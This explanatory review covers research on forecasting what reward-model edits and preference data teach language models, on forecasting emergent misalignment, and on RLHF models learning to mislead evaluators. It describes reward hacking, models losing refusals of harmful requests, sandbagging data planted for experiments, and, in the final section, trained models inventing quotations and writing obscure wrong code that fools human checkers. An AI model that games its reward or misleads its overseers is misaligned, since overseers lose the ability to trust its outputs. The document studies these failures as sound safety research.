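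Each of the four features had a higher and a lower setting, allowing 16 combinations. Wang and colleagues used a balanced half of these to make eight edited reward models. They started from six parent policies with 1.7 billion parameters, already trained for 600 steps against the original proxy, and trained each for another 50 steps against the placebo. From each parent they then ran the placebo and the eight edited models for 200 steps, with the same random seed and prompt order, making 54 runs in total. They used the RL method RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Before any of these runs, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every parent, scored them with all the reward models and wrote down the forecasts.

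The covariance predictor was compared with the price predictor, an alternative from economics that multiplies the change in each feature's price by the covariances between features. The price predictor should work if the reward model adds up the values of the listed features, but the proxy did not. Deleting headers and bold text lowered a response's reward by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum of the separate effects.

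### What the forecasts got right

For 20 of the 24 combinations of edit and feature, the forecast had the same sign at all six parents, and all 20 signs were correct at steps 160 to 200. The price predictor also got all 20 right. A simpler rule would have done well too. In the published averages, headers and list markers moved in the direction of their own price change under all six edits in the main analysis, so a developer who predicted this would have been right in all 12 cases.

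The sizes of the changes are a better test. Wang and colleagues calculate how much of the change each predictor explains as 1 minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared changes, so a forecast of no change scores 0%.

| Feature | Covariance predictor | Price predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three together | 82% | 50% |

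Nearly all of the covariance predictor's advantage comes from length. None of the edits targeted length, but the edited reward models scored longer responses differently, and only the covariance with the full change in score captures this. The price predictor predicted the wrong sign for length under two of the edits.

The 84% for length is still less impressive than it looks, because responses grew longer under all six edits and the measure gives full credit for predicting that. Based on the published averages, a forecast of the same increase under every edit would explain 87% of the change in length, compared with 91% for the covariance forecast. The covariance predictor was useful for showing before training that length would rise, but it was less good at showing which edits would raise it most.

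These results omit two of the eight edits because responses grew too long. Both edits raised the reward for summaries and lowered it for headers. By step 200, 48% of responses under one edit and 30% under the other had reached the 1,024-token limit, compared with 2% to 3% under the placebo. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude any edit for which this share exceeded 10%. The exclusion did not help the covariance predictor, which explains 83% with all eight edits included, while the price predictor falls to 15%. But a developer would not know before training which edits to exclude. Wang and colleagues had also chosen the large increase for summaries because smaller ones failed their validation, and it may have been too large for a first-order forecast when combined with a cut for headers.

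Replacing the proxy with a better reward model is a more realistic test. Starting from three of the parents, Wang and colleagues switched to Qwen reward models trained on 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, or to a Llama model trained on 20,000. They kept the values of κ from the earlier runs, so the forecast used nothing from the new runs. It got all seven stable directions right, and the covariance predictor explained 66% of the change. When they later added the other three parents, it explained 74%. The largest miss was under the Llama model, where headers increased about three times as much as forecast.

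The forecasts also worked with GRPO, an RL method that divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. With GRPO, the covariance predictor got all 22 stable directions right and explained 75% of the change, while the price predictor explained 55%.

The theory predicted the final size of a change less well. Wang and colleagues increased the reward for formatting and trained for 400 steps with each of three KL coefficients (β). The policy initially added formatting at about the same rate with all three, as the theory predicts. It levelled off at 7.4 extra elements per response with β = 0.0025 and at 3.9 with β = 0.01. At the theoretical optimum, quadrupling β would cut the change to a quarter, but here the change fell only to about half. They suggest that the optimiser also pulls the policy towards its starting point, as if β were about 0.0065 larger.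 In a later experiment, the estimate of this extra amount was 0.0029 after the reward was increased and zero after it was reduced, so a developer can't treat it as a constant.

### Why a short pilot run would have misled

Developers care more about whether an edit to the reward model improves quality than about the number of headers. They can replace f in the formula with the gold reward, or with rent, which is the proxy reward minus the gold reward. The forecast then covers ways of exploiting the reward model that nobody has listed.

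The forecast worked at first. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted ranking of the six edits by their effect on rent had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking, but by steps 160 to 200 the correlation had fallen to −0.77. The table gives each edit's rent compared with the placebo, in standard deviations, and how much further the policy had moved.

| Headers | List markers | Summaries | Resource lists | Rent, steps 20–30 | Rent, steps 160–200 | Extra KL per token, steps 160–200 |
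|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | Lower | Higher | −0.029 | +0.232 | 0.091 |
| Lower | Lower | Lower | Same | −0.008 | +0.106 | 0.069 |
| Higher | Higher | Lower | Same | −0.006 | +0.160 | 0.045 |
| Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | −0.001 | +0.004 | 0.006 |
| Higher | Lower | Higher | Same | +0.023 | +0.070 | −0.001 |
| Higher | Lower | Lower | Higher | +0.024 | +0.100 | 0.008 |

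A developer who ran each edit for 30 steps and kept the one with the lowest rent would have chosen the first row, which ended with the highest rent. The observed ranking at step 25 had a correlation of −0.77 with the observed ranking at step 200, so the pilot would have been as wrong as the forecast. Both the pilot and the forecast measure the policy's first response to an edit. The early differences span only about 0.05 standard deviations, while the later ones are several times larger and have a different source. In most runs, rent began to rise after step 50, so a 30-step pilot would have ended too soon to detect the increase.

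The late rise in rent reflected a loss of quality. The score from the original proxy barely moved, but gold reward ended below the placebo's under all six edits. The edit with the best forecast for gold reward was predicted to gain 0.011 before any scaling by κ, but it finished 0.220 standard deviations down.

With only six edits, a random ordering would give a correlation of magnitude 0.77 or more about one time in ten. However, the correlation was negative for each of the six parents, and the reversal appeared again in two further batches. In one, Wang and colleagues rescaled the reward models to give their scores equal spread, since a wider spread acts like a higher learning rate under RLOO. The late correlation in that batch was −0.60. The other batch used GRPO, and its late correlation was −0.83. Both batches reused the six edits and three of the parents, so they rule out some explanations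 but don't show that other edits would behave this way.

The three real upgrades ranked in the same order at the early and late measurements, with the Qwen model trained on 80,000 pairs best at both. Rent fell and gold reward rose under each upgrade, as forecast. Predicting the order correctly is weaker evidence than predicting every direction correctly, because three upgrades have only six possible orders.

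### Distance travelled

Wang and colleagues think that the forecast becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the responses used to compute it. Across the six edits, the extra KL at the end of the run had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the forecast's error late in the run. The two edits that lowered the reward for headers moved the policy furthest, and the use of headers fell by two to three times the forecast amount. But one of the two edits that raised the reward for both formatting features had the second-highest late error, so lower rewards for headers cannot fully explain the errors.

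They noticed this pattern after seeing the results, then designed a test of it. In 27 new runs, they compared the placebo with an increase and an equal decrease in the weight on formatting, at three values of β. As they had predicted, the policy again moved further after the decrease. But the correlation between distance and gold reward was only −0.35, short of the −0.5 they had set as the threshold for success. The GRPO batch passed a weaker test, also set in advance, which required only a positive correlation between extra KL and late rent. It seems fairly safe to say that decreasing the weight moves the policy further, but it is unclear whether the distance itself lowers quality.

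More direct evidence comes from recomputing the covariance at step 400 of these runs. With the changed reward model, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at β = 0.02. At β = 0.005 it had changed sign, so the reward model meant to discourage formatting now tended to reward it in the policy's new responses. Wang and colleagues do not know why. They proposed this analysis after seeing how the runs ended, so it is exploratory too.

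They point out that none of the real upgrades lowered the reward for headers, which fits their explanation. The size of the effects may also matter. The best upgrade was forecast to lower rent by 0.065 before scaling, about seven times the largest forecast for a planted edit. Later drift is less likely to reverse a large initial advantage. If this is right, similar forecasts for two edits give a developer little reason to prefer either.

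### A procedure for comparing reward models

Wang and colleagues recommend a procedure that a team could follow before replacing a reward model:

1. Sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy, with the settings that RL will use.
2. Score every response with both reward models, on the scale that RL will use. For GRPO, also divide each score by the standard deviation for its prompt.
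3. For each behaviour of interest, compute the covariance with the difference in scores within each prompt, and average it over prompts.
4. Repeat this with a gold reward or a stronger judge to forecast the first change in quality.
5. Use the signs to forecast directions. To forecast sizes, fit κ for each behaviour on an earlier edit in the same training pipeline.
6. Track the KL divergence during the run, and repeat the first three steps on new samples at a checkpoint.

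Sampling with 200 prompts takes 3,200 responses, about 3% of what a single 200-step run generated in these experiments. Labelling the responses can take more resources if the behaviour needs a judge. Fitting κ separately for each behaviour matters because its value can vary widely. It was between 41 and 49 for headers, list markers and length, but only about 4 for resource lists, which were rare in the parents' responses.

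Recomputing at a checkpoint can show that the original forecast no longer holds, but by then the team has paid for part of the run. Nobody can yet predict before training how the covariance will change. For a close choice between two edits, a longer pilot with regular gold checks is safer than a forecast or a 30-step pilot.

Rare behaviours are also hard to forecast this way. If one response in 1,000 shows a behaviour, the 3,200 samples will contain about three examples, too few for a reliable covariance. The 102,400 responses generated in the 200-step run will contain about 100. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how small models trained on a puzzle with RL pick up rare actions. Each run learned the rare action everywhere or not at all. The best predictor was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action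 would win, and about 35 such groups gave even odds of learning it. The threshold depends on the training settings, so a developer can't apply the figure of 35 to a language model. But the result suggests that a run can pick up a behaviour that is almost absent from the samples, and that an average forecast describes an all-or-nothing outcome poorly.

### How far one testbed carries

All the forecasts are for one policy size, one family of proxy reward models and mostly one RL method. The paper dates from November 2026 and seems to have no independent replication or published criticism yet. Its evidence from other edits is weaker than its main experiment. The covariance ranked 13 earlier fixes from the rent study by their effect on rent with a correlation of 0.97 at step 100, but Wang and colleagues already knew those outcomes. Seven of the fixes were audits that put gold reward into the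 training reward, most with an explicit fine on rent, so a forecast of less rent is unsurprising. The correlation for gold reward was only 0.40.

The derivation does not depend on model size, and work on other systems supports parts of it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start from the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how a trait changes under selection. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic questions with four options, each with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half of the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in testing. When they were right 25% of the time, no better than a guess, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training. In the first case, following the hint correlated with reward, so training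 increased it even though it was not directly rewarded.

Soubki and colleagues' formula closely matched the measured changes, but they acknowledge that it can only account for changes that have already happened, because it uses the policy's probabilities after each update. Their second experiment comes closer to a forecast. They tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model, and those that correlated with reward before training generally moved in the expected direction. Most of this movement happened within three to five steps, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

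*CriticHack* (2026) made similar forecasts for a task in which a robot could stack the wrong cube. Its predictions, based on the policy's behaviour before training, were correct in all three arrangements of the task. *PoEM* (2026) instead previews the effect of a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. Its developers have not tested whether it predicts unintended effects of preference training, such as rare failures.

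The forecast directions probably carry over to larger models better than the sizes do, because κ depends on the learning rate, the length of the run and the behaviour. It is harder to say how long a forecast would stay accurate in other runs, because the parents had already trained for 650 steps before the edits, and a policy fresh from SFT might move away from its starting samples much faster. Wang and colleagues suggest using the method for refusals, but they forecast only features that a simple program can count. For refusals or sycophancy, a team would need a judge to label the samples, and any systematic error in the labels would bias the forecast.

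## Reading the training data before the run

The covariance forecasts require samples from the current policy and scores from a reward model. A developer preparing a DPO run may have only a file of preference pairs whose responses other models wrote. That file still contains evidence about what the run will do. Much of the research on reading such files uses Dolci, the open post-training data that the Allen Institute for AI published with its OLMo 3 language models.

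The DPO set for OLMo 3's instruction-following models contains 259,922 pairs. At one minute per pair, reading them all would take a person about 4,300 hours, so a developer has to rely on samples, statistics or another model's summary. Any of these might show that preferred responses differ from rejected ones in some way. That wouldn't establish that the model will learn the difference, or that learning it would make the model worse.

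### What makes a useful set of pairs

The OLMo 3 models that reason before answering went through SFT, then DPO on pairs built to have a high contrast between the two responses, and finally RL on tasks with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports gains at every stage, and RL achieved more after DPO than directly after SFT. Testing a model right after DPO can therefore underestimate the value of the preference dataset.

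*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes what is in the instruction-following set. Some pairs come from a method called delta learning, others come from a judge model, and 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when both are weak. If so, a developer can make pairs easily by having a larger and a smaller model answer the same prompt and marking the larger model's answer as preferred.

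To find out what matters in such data, the researchers who proposed the hypothesis built 21 preference datasets from one pool of 100,000 prompts. They varied the quality gap between the two responses and the quality of the preferred one. For DPO they tried three learning rates and two values of β. This makes the comparison fairer, because a dataset can look bad just because the learning rate didn't suit it. They tested the models on eleven benchmarks.

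A sweep also adds a risk, since the best of six noisy scores is usually too high. Keeping some benchmarks out of the choice of model guards against this. When the OLMo 3 developers extended their base models to longer texts, they used one benchmark, RULER, to guide their choices and saved another, HELMET, for the final versions, though they acknowledge that the two overlap.

A large quality gap does not guarantee a large gain. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares the preference mixture designed for OLMo 2 1B with datasets in which a single pair of models wrote all the responses. The table gives the percentage-point change in a small model's scores on seven benchmarks.

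| Source of the responses | Average change | Instruction following | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 2 mixture | +3.18 | +9.23 | +2.17 |
| OLMo 2 32B and 1B | +1.32 | +5.76 | +0.58 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 1B | +0.78 | +4.32 | +0.19 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | +0.33 | +1.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | +0.17 | +0.36 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | +0.15 | −0.36 | +0.24 |

Replacing a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 32-billion-parameter one made the gap much wider but hardly changed the result. The model family seems to matter more than the gap, although many of these changes are small enough to be noise. On HumanEval, one of the coding benchmarks, two extra correct answers raise the score by 1.22 points.

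These comparisons measure capabilities, mostly as averages. They can help a developer choose between datasets, but they don't show which habits a model will also pick up.

### Finding what the labels reward

Bhalla and colleagues looked for such habits in Dolci before training on its preference pairs. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data, then analysed its internal activations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here about 65,000. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as religious scripture or the wording of a refusal. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree on which layer of the model the researchers used, so an exact replication would need their code.)

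Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers grouped those that tend to be active together, which gave 814 clusters. They then searched for places in the data where the labels favour a cluster:

1. For every preference pair, add up each cluster's activity over both responses, and sort the pairs into 512 groups with similar activity.
2. For every pair and cluster, count the features that appear only in the preferred response, subtract those that appear only in the rejected one, and divide by the number of features in the cluster.
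3. Compare the average of this score inside a group with its average in the rest of the data.
4. Repeat the comparison on two halves of the data, and keep only results with the same sign in both.

The first step adds up both responses, so the grouping does not depend on which one the judge preferred. If it did, the method would group pairs because their labels favour a concept and then find that their labels favour it. Comparing each group with the rest of the data removes differences that run through the whole dataset. For example, if preferred responses are generally longer, most features will appear in them slightly more often.

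The third step uses Welch's two-sample test, which divides the difference in averages by its standard error:

z = (average inside − average outside) / √(s²_in/n_in + s²_out/n_out),

where s² is the variance of the score and n the number of pairs. Suppose a cluster has 10 features. A pair with four of them only in the preferred response and one only in the rejected response scores 0.3. If 400 pairs in a group average 0.05, the other pairs average 0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.2 in both, the standard error is about 0.01 and z is about 4.

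With 814 clusters and 512 groups there are about 417,000 combinations, so about 21,000 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Half of all random differences would also have the same sign in both halves of the data. The order in which a developer reads the findings therefore matters more than whether each one passes the test. Bhalla and colleagues rank combinations by the smaller of the two half-sample effects, which puts large, repeatable differences at the top.

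This search finds concepts that the labels favour across broad parts of the data. A second version starts from the prompts and finds how preferred responses differ when the prompt is about a particular subject. It can distinguish data that reward refusing dangerous requests from data that reward refusing ordinary requests for advice.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) had already used interpretability tools to describe preference data. Bhalla and colleagues also trained on the data and checked their predictions.

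Their score is closely related to the covariance predictor. Suppose that both responses come from the policy, that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that reward gaps are small. For any feature f, the expected difference between the preferred and the rejected response is then

E[(f₁ − f₂)·(2σ(r₁ − r₂) − 1)] ≈ ½·E[(f₁ − f₂)(r₁ − r₂)] = Cov(f, r).

A simple count in the labelled data estimates the quantity that determines the first change in f. This estimate is less reliable when other models wrote the responses, because those responses may vary in ways that the policy's own do not.

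### Whether the model learns it

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on all the DPO pairs and sampled its responses to Dolci prompts before and after training. For the broad search, the predicted changes in feature clusters explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). For the search by prompt subject, the predictions explained 58%. Many of those subjects each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

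An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a forecast that needs no DPO run, but the test used prompts from the same dataset. The result shows that the model learned what the labels favoured on familiar prompts, but it doesn't measure how far the change would carry over to new ones.

The broad search predicted that the model would comply with more unsafe requests, because Dolci contains groups of pairs whose preferred responses comply with such requests. After training, the model did worse on HarmBench, a test of compliance with harmful requests, and on XSTest, which also contains harmless requests that look dangerous. In one published example, the SFT model refused an unsafe request, while the DPO model largely complied and added disclaimers.

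The search by subject led to four narrower predictions, and all four predicted behaviours became more common. The trained model agreed more readily with users' speculative ideas about physics, and it wrote more fan fiction with questionable content. It was better at naming the benchmark a question came from, which makes its test scores less trustworthy. When asked about sensitive subjects, it also added more links, almost all of them invented.

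These behaviours were among the most striking findings, and Bhalla and colleagues report no success rate for a random selection of the written predictions. Given the lower R², many of the behaviours in the weaker predictions probably did not appear. The physics finding also did not extend to sycophancy in general. On a broad set of sycophancy tests, the SFT model already scored high and DPO changed its score only slightly. The researchers found little clearly sycophantic data outside the physics group.

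In a separate experiment, researchers deliberately planted habits such as overconfidence and excessive formality. They rewrote the responses to about 5% of the SFT prompts to show the habit, and replaced about 5% of the DPO pairs with pairs whose preferred response showed it. The SFT change was necessary because DPO has difficulty amplifying a behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. One planted habit was using the word "goblin" in unrelated answers, which had already appeared by accident in commercial models. Without correction, the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions.

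A forecast based on the labels can also get the direction of a change wrong. In the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, every pair with one refusal and one non-refusal favoured the refusal, so this method would presumably have predicted more refusals. Likelihood displacement reduced them instead, so a developer using DPO also needs to check for displacement, for example with the CHES score.

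### Whether the result is worse

Bhalla and colleagues compared SFT and DPO versions of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The DPO versions refused fewer harmful requests, but they also refused fewer harmless ones and scored higher on general benchmarks. The developer of a public chatbot might find this tradeoff unacceptable, while a company that filters dangerous requests before they reach the model might welcome it. Developers can predict fewer refusals by reading the data, but whether that result is acceptable depends on how the model will be used.

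The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on the Tulu 3 preference data, so the loss of refusals also occurs with data other than Dolci. Training on either dataset rewards helpful answers, and a model can learn to be more helpful partly by refusing less. A developer who wants only some of that change has to alter the training signal.

### Changing what the model learns

Bhalla and colleagues tested four corrections, all meant to reduce the model's incentive to learn an unwanted concept:

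- **Data filtering** removes examples, or individual tokens, in which the concept appears.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.
- **Activation steering** shifts the model's internal activations towards the concept during training, which makes the behaviour likely without any change to the weights.
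- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the concept from the reward.

In DPO, reward shaping changes the loss on a pair to

−log σ(β·m + λ·a),

where m is the usual margin between the two responses, a is how much more strongly the preferred response shows the concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The strength of an update is proportional to σ(−β·m − λ·a). At the start of training m is zero, so a pair with no difference in the concept has a weight of 0.5. If λ·a is 2, the weight drops to 0.12, and if λ·a is −2, it rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns less from pairs whose labels agree with the unwanted concept and more from pairs whose labels go against it.

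| Correction | Planted habits | Heavy formatting | Lost refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Weaker on broad traits when removing tokens | Among the best when removing tokens | Could limit the loss but not add refusals |
| Inoculation prompting | Reduced them | Less consistent | No consistent improvement |
| Activation steering | Reduced them | Less consistent | Worked only after a change of method |
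| Reward shaping | Reduced them | Among the best | The most consistent improvement |

Reward shaping did best on refusals because a larger λ can push the model further than the data alone would. Across the four models, it was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones. Steering towards refusal on the preferred responses worked poorly and made the model less sensitive to that direction in its activations. Steering on the rejected responses worked better. Some rejected responses were refusals, which DPO was therefore training the model to avoid, and steering weakened this effect.

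The corrections were less precise than their descriptions suggest. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model usually also produced fewer tables, emojis and dashes. Corrections based on single features of the sparse autoencoder had fewer side effects but reduced the targeted behavior less.

The narrow behaviours were even harder to correct. Bhalla and colleagues report the best correction they found for each of the four, and only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering out fan-fiction examples did not stop DPO from increasing the questionable content. The SFT data contained a much larger group of such examples, so the model had probably learned the behaviour already, and other DPO pairs could then have strengthened it. A developer who reads only the preference data would miss the examples in the SFT data.

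Reward shaping had little effect on general sycophancy. Stronger corrections only returned it to the level of the SFT model, and very strong ones lowered benchmark scores. Making the model more playful was easy, but benchmark scores fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the correction. The researchers suggest that a correction needs enough examples in the data that isolate the concept.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from a dataset

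Bhalla and colleagues' method needs access to a model's activations. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict a model's misbehaviour by reading its training data. Such forecasts can be made before the run starts, unlike those based on early training logs. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on data with a narrow flaw makes a model misbehave much more widely.

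Chen and colleagues' benchmark has over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make one failure more common. To find the answers, they fine-tuned the models and tested them with 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, each with one misaligned option. A failure counts as more common if the model chooses the misaligned option significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase is larger than training on harmless data usually causes in the same model.

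The main test has 426 cases in which both the model and the dataset are new to the forecaster, and the five test models are more capable than any it learned from. The failure emerged in 95 of them. Chen and colleagues measure forecasts mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

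Seventeen frontier models were shown 100 training examples and asked directly for a probability. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour after training scored 0.45. Forecasters scored between 0.72 and 0.76 when they also received results from weaker models trained on the same dataset, but getting those results requires the kind of training runs that forecasting is supposed to avoid.

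Chen and colleagues' own forecaster scored 0.801. It uses one language model to examine the dataset with search and sampling tools and write a short report. A second model reads the report and scores how consistently the data encourage each failure. A logistic regression then combines four inputs to produce the forecast.

| Input | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs | +0.96 |
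| Coherence | How consistently the dataset encourages this failure | −0.50 |
| Breadth | The dataset's highest coherence score for any failure | +2.40 |
| Susceptibility | How often the model chooses the misaligned option before training | −0.19 |

The weights apply to inputs measured in standard deviations from their averages, and the constant is −1.97. When all inputs are average, the forecast is therefore σ(−1.97), or 12%. If coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation above average, the forecast is σ(−0.07), or 48%. If the failure's base rate is also one standard deviation above average, the forecast is 71%.

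Coherence and breadth are strongly correlated (0.97), so the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The negative weight on coherence therefore does not mean that encouraging a failure prevents it. Removing coherence leaves the AUROC essentially unchanged.

The base rate alone scores 0.713, better than any frontier model asked directly. But it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure, so it scores exactly 0.5 on comparisons within one kind of failure and cannot help a developer choose between datasets. On those comparisons, adding susceptibility raises the score to 0.70 and using all four inputs raises it to 0.79, so reading the data adds useful information.

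The forecaster mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. It is much less informative about which model will be affected, because three of its inputs are the same for every model and the fourth has little weight. Up to 40% of the variation in outcomes depends on the particular combination of model and dataset, though some of that is noise. A given model may not learn what a dataset encourages, even if the forecaster rates the dataset as hazardous.

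To act on a forecast, a developer also needs accurate probabilities. This forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, is 0.134. Always forecasting 22%, the share of cases where a failure emerged, would score 0.173. Given the same four inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

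Even the best forecaster would give many false alarms. It was right 69.7% of the time on a version of the test with equal numbers of both outcomes. If it is equally accurate on both outcomes, only about 40% of its warnings would be correct at the original rate of 22%. A warning would therefore justify looking more closely at a dataset, but not rejecting it.

All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so they may not hold for preference training. In DPO, unlike in SFT, the effect of a response depends on the response it is paired with. If the judge prefers a flattering answer to an even more flattering one, training on that pair could make a model less sycophantic, but a forecaster that read only the preferred answers would probably predict more sycophancy. Chen and colleagues have not tested the forecaster on pairs.

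### Removing the examples behind a warning

A warning would be more useful if it also showed which examples to remove. Chen and colleagues mixed harmless answers with sycophantic business advice and sandbagging (coding help that was deliberately worse than the model could give), and asked a language model to remove the bad examples. It caught 2% of the sandbagging with the original prompt and no findings from the forecaster, 9% with a more neutral prompt, and 21% with the forecaster's findings in its prompt.

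They also filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset not designed to cause misbehaviour, and kept 756. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the filtered data showed less misalignment than those trained on all 1,000 conversations, but the gains were mostly tiny. For GPT-4.1, filtering cut the average increase in misaligned answers from 1.28 to 1.17 percentage points, while deleting the same number of conversations at random cut it further, to 0.73. For Qwen3.5-4B, filtering cut the increase from 2.05 to 0.92 points, while random deletion raised it to 4.08.

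Filtering helped more when the data contained something definite to remove. When the researchers replaced 10% of the conversations with sycophantic advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

Multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation, so Chen and colleagues ran 1,500 open-ended audits of each version of GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool from Anthropic. In each audit, one model talks to the target for up to 30 turns and another rates how concerning the target's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.82 for the untrained model, 2.95 for the model trained on all the conversations, and 2.91 for the one trained on the filtered conversations. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. In audits of up to 10 turns, the model trained on the filtered conversations did slightly worse than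 the one trained on all of them.

The audit could not have shown a large benefit, because training on the unfiltered conversations had raised the score by only 0.13, which is within the margin of error. Auditing models trained on the version with added sycophantic advice would be a fairer test, because filtering had more to remove there.

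## When the people checking the model are misled

An audit of a finished model helps only if the auditor, human or machine, can tell good answers from bad ones. Preference training can make this harder. If a policy earns reward when people approve of its answers, it can gain by giving better answers or by making its mistakes more difficult to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separated these two effects by comparing people's verdicts with an answer key, before and after training. (They are a different group from the Wen and colleagues who trained reward models on reversed labels.)

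### Approval without correctness

The first task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The answer key came from three to five people with no time limit. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

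For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments and the other on 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. Evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward, 0.63 with other evaluators' verdicts and 0.49 with the answer key.

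They trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO, then had people judge 250 questions per task. For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The judges didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

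| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

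Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The answer key exposed the problem because a wrong answer is still wrong when a persuasive argument for it changes a reader's verdict. Asking more people to judge under the same conditions would have measured approval more precisely and made a developer more confident in an improvement that had not happened.

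As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models using the answer key itself as the reward. Correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. The reward didn't cover explanations, so the question-answering model's explanations stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

### How wrong answers became convincing

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. In a question about open-access journals, the untrained model gave a vague argument about publishers saving money. The trained model supported the same wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. Before training, its arguments sometimes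 began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made them easy to reject. Training removed many of these contradictions without making the answers more accurate.

On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. On one problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator caught only the untrained model's error. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on their own tests, and the reward imitated that kind of check.

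A policy can mislead the people checking it without any intention to deceive. PPO makes rewarded outputs more likely, and a wrong program that passes two easy tests gets the same reward as a correct one.

### How fair the experiment was

Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at ordinary speed, so evaluators with three minutes could search the passage but not read it all. Wen and colleagues point out that people who supply preference data often spend even less time, perhaps a minute. The three-minute limit is therefore realistic for collecting training data, but people carefully checking a model before release could be given more time. Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain.

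Lack of effort or skill is a less likely explanation. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Wen and colleagues had also dismissed careless candidates after a training phase, keeping 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. But the programming result, based on only ten programmers, is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and specialists might have done better.

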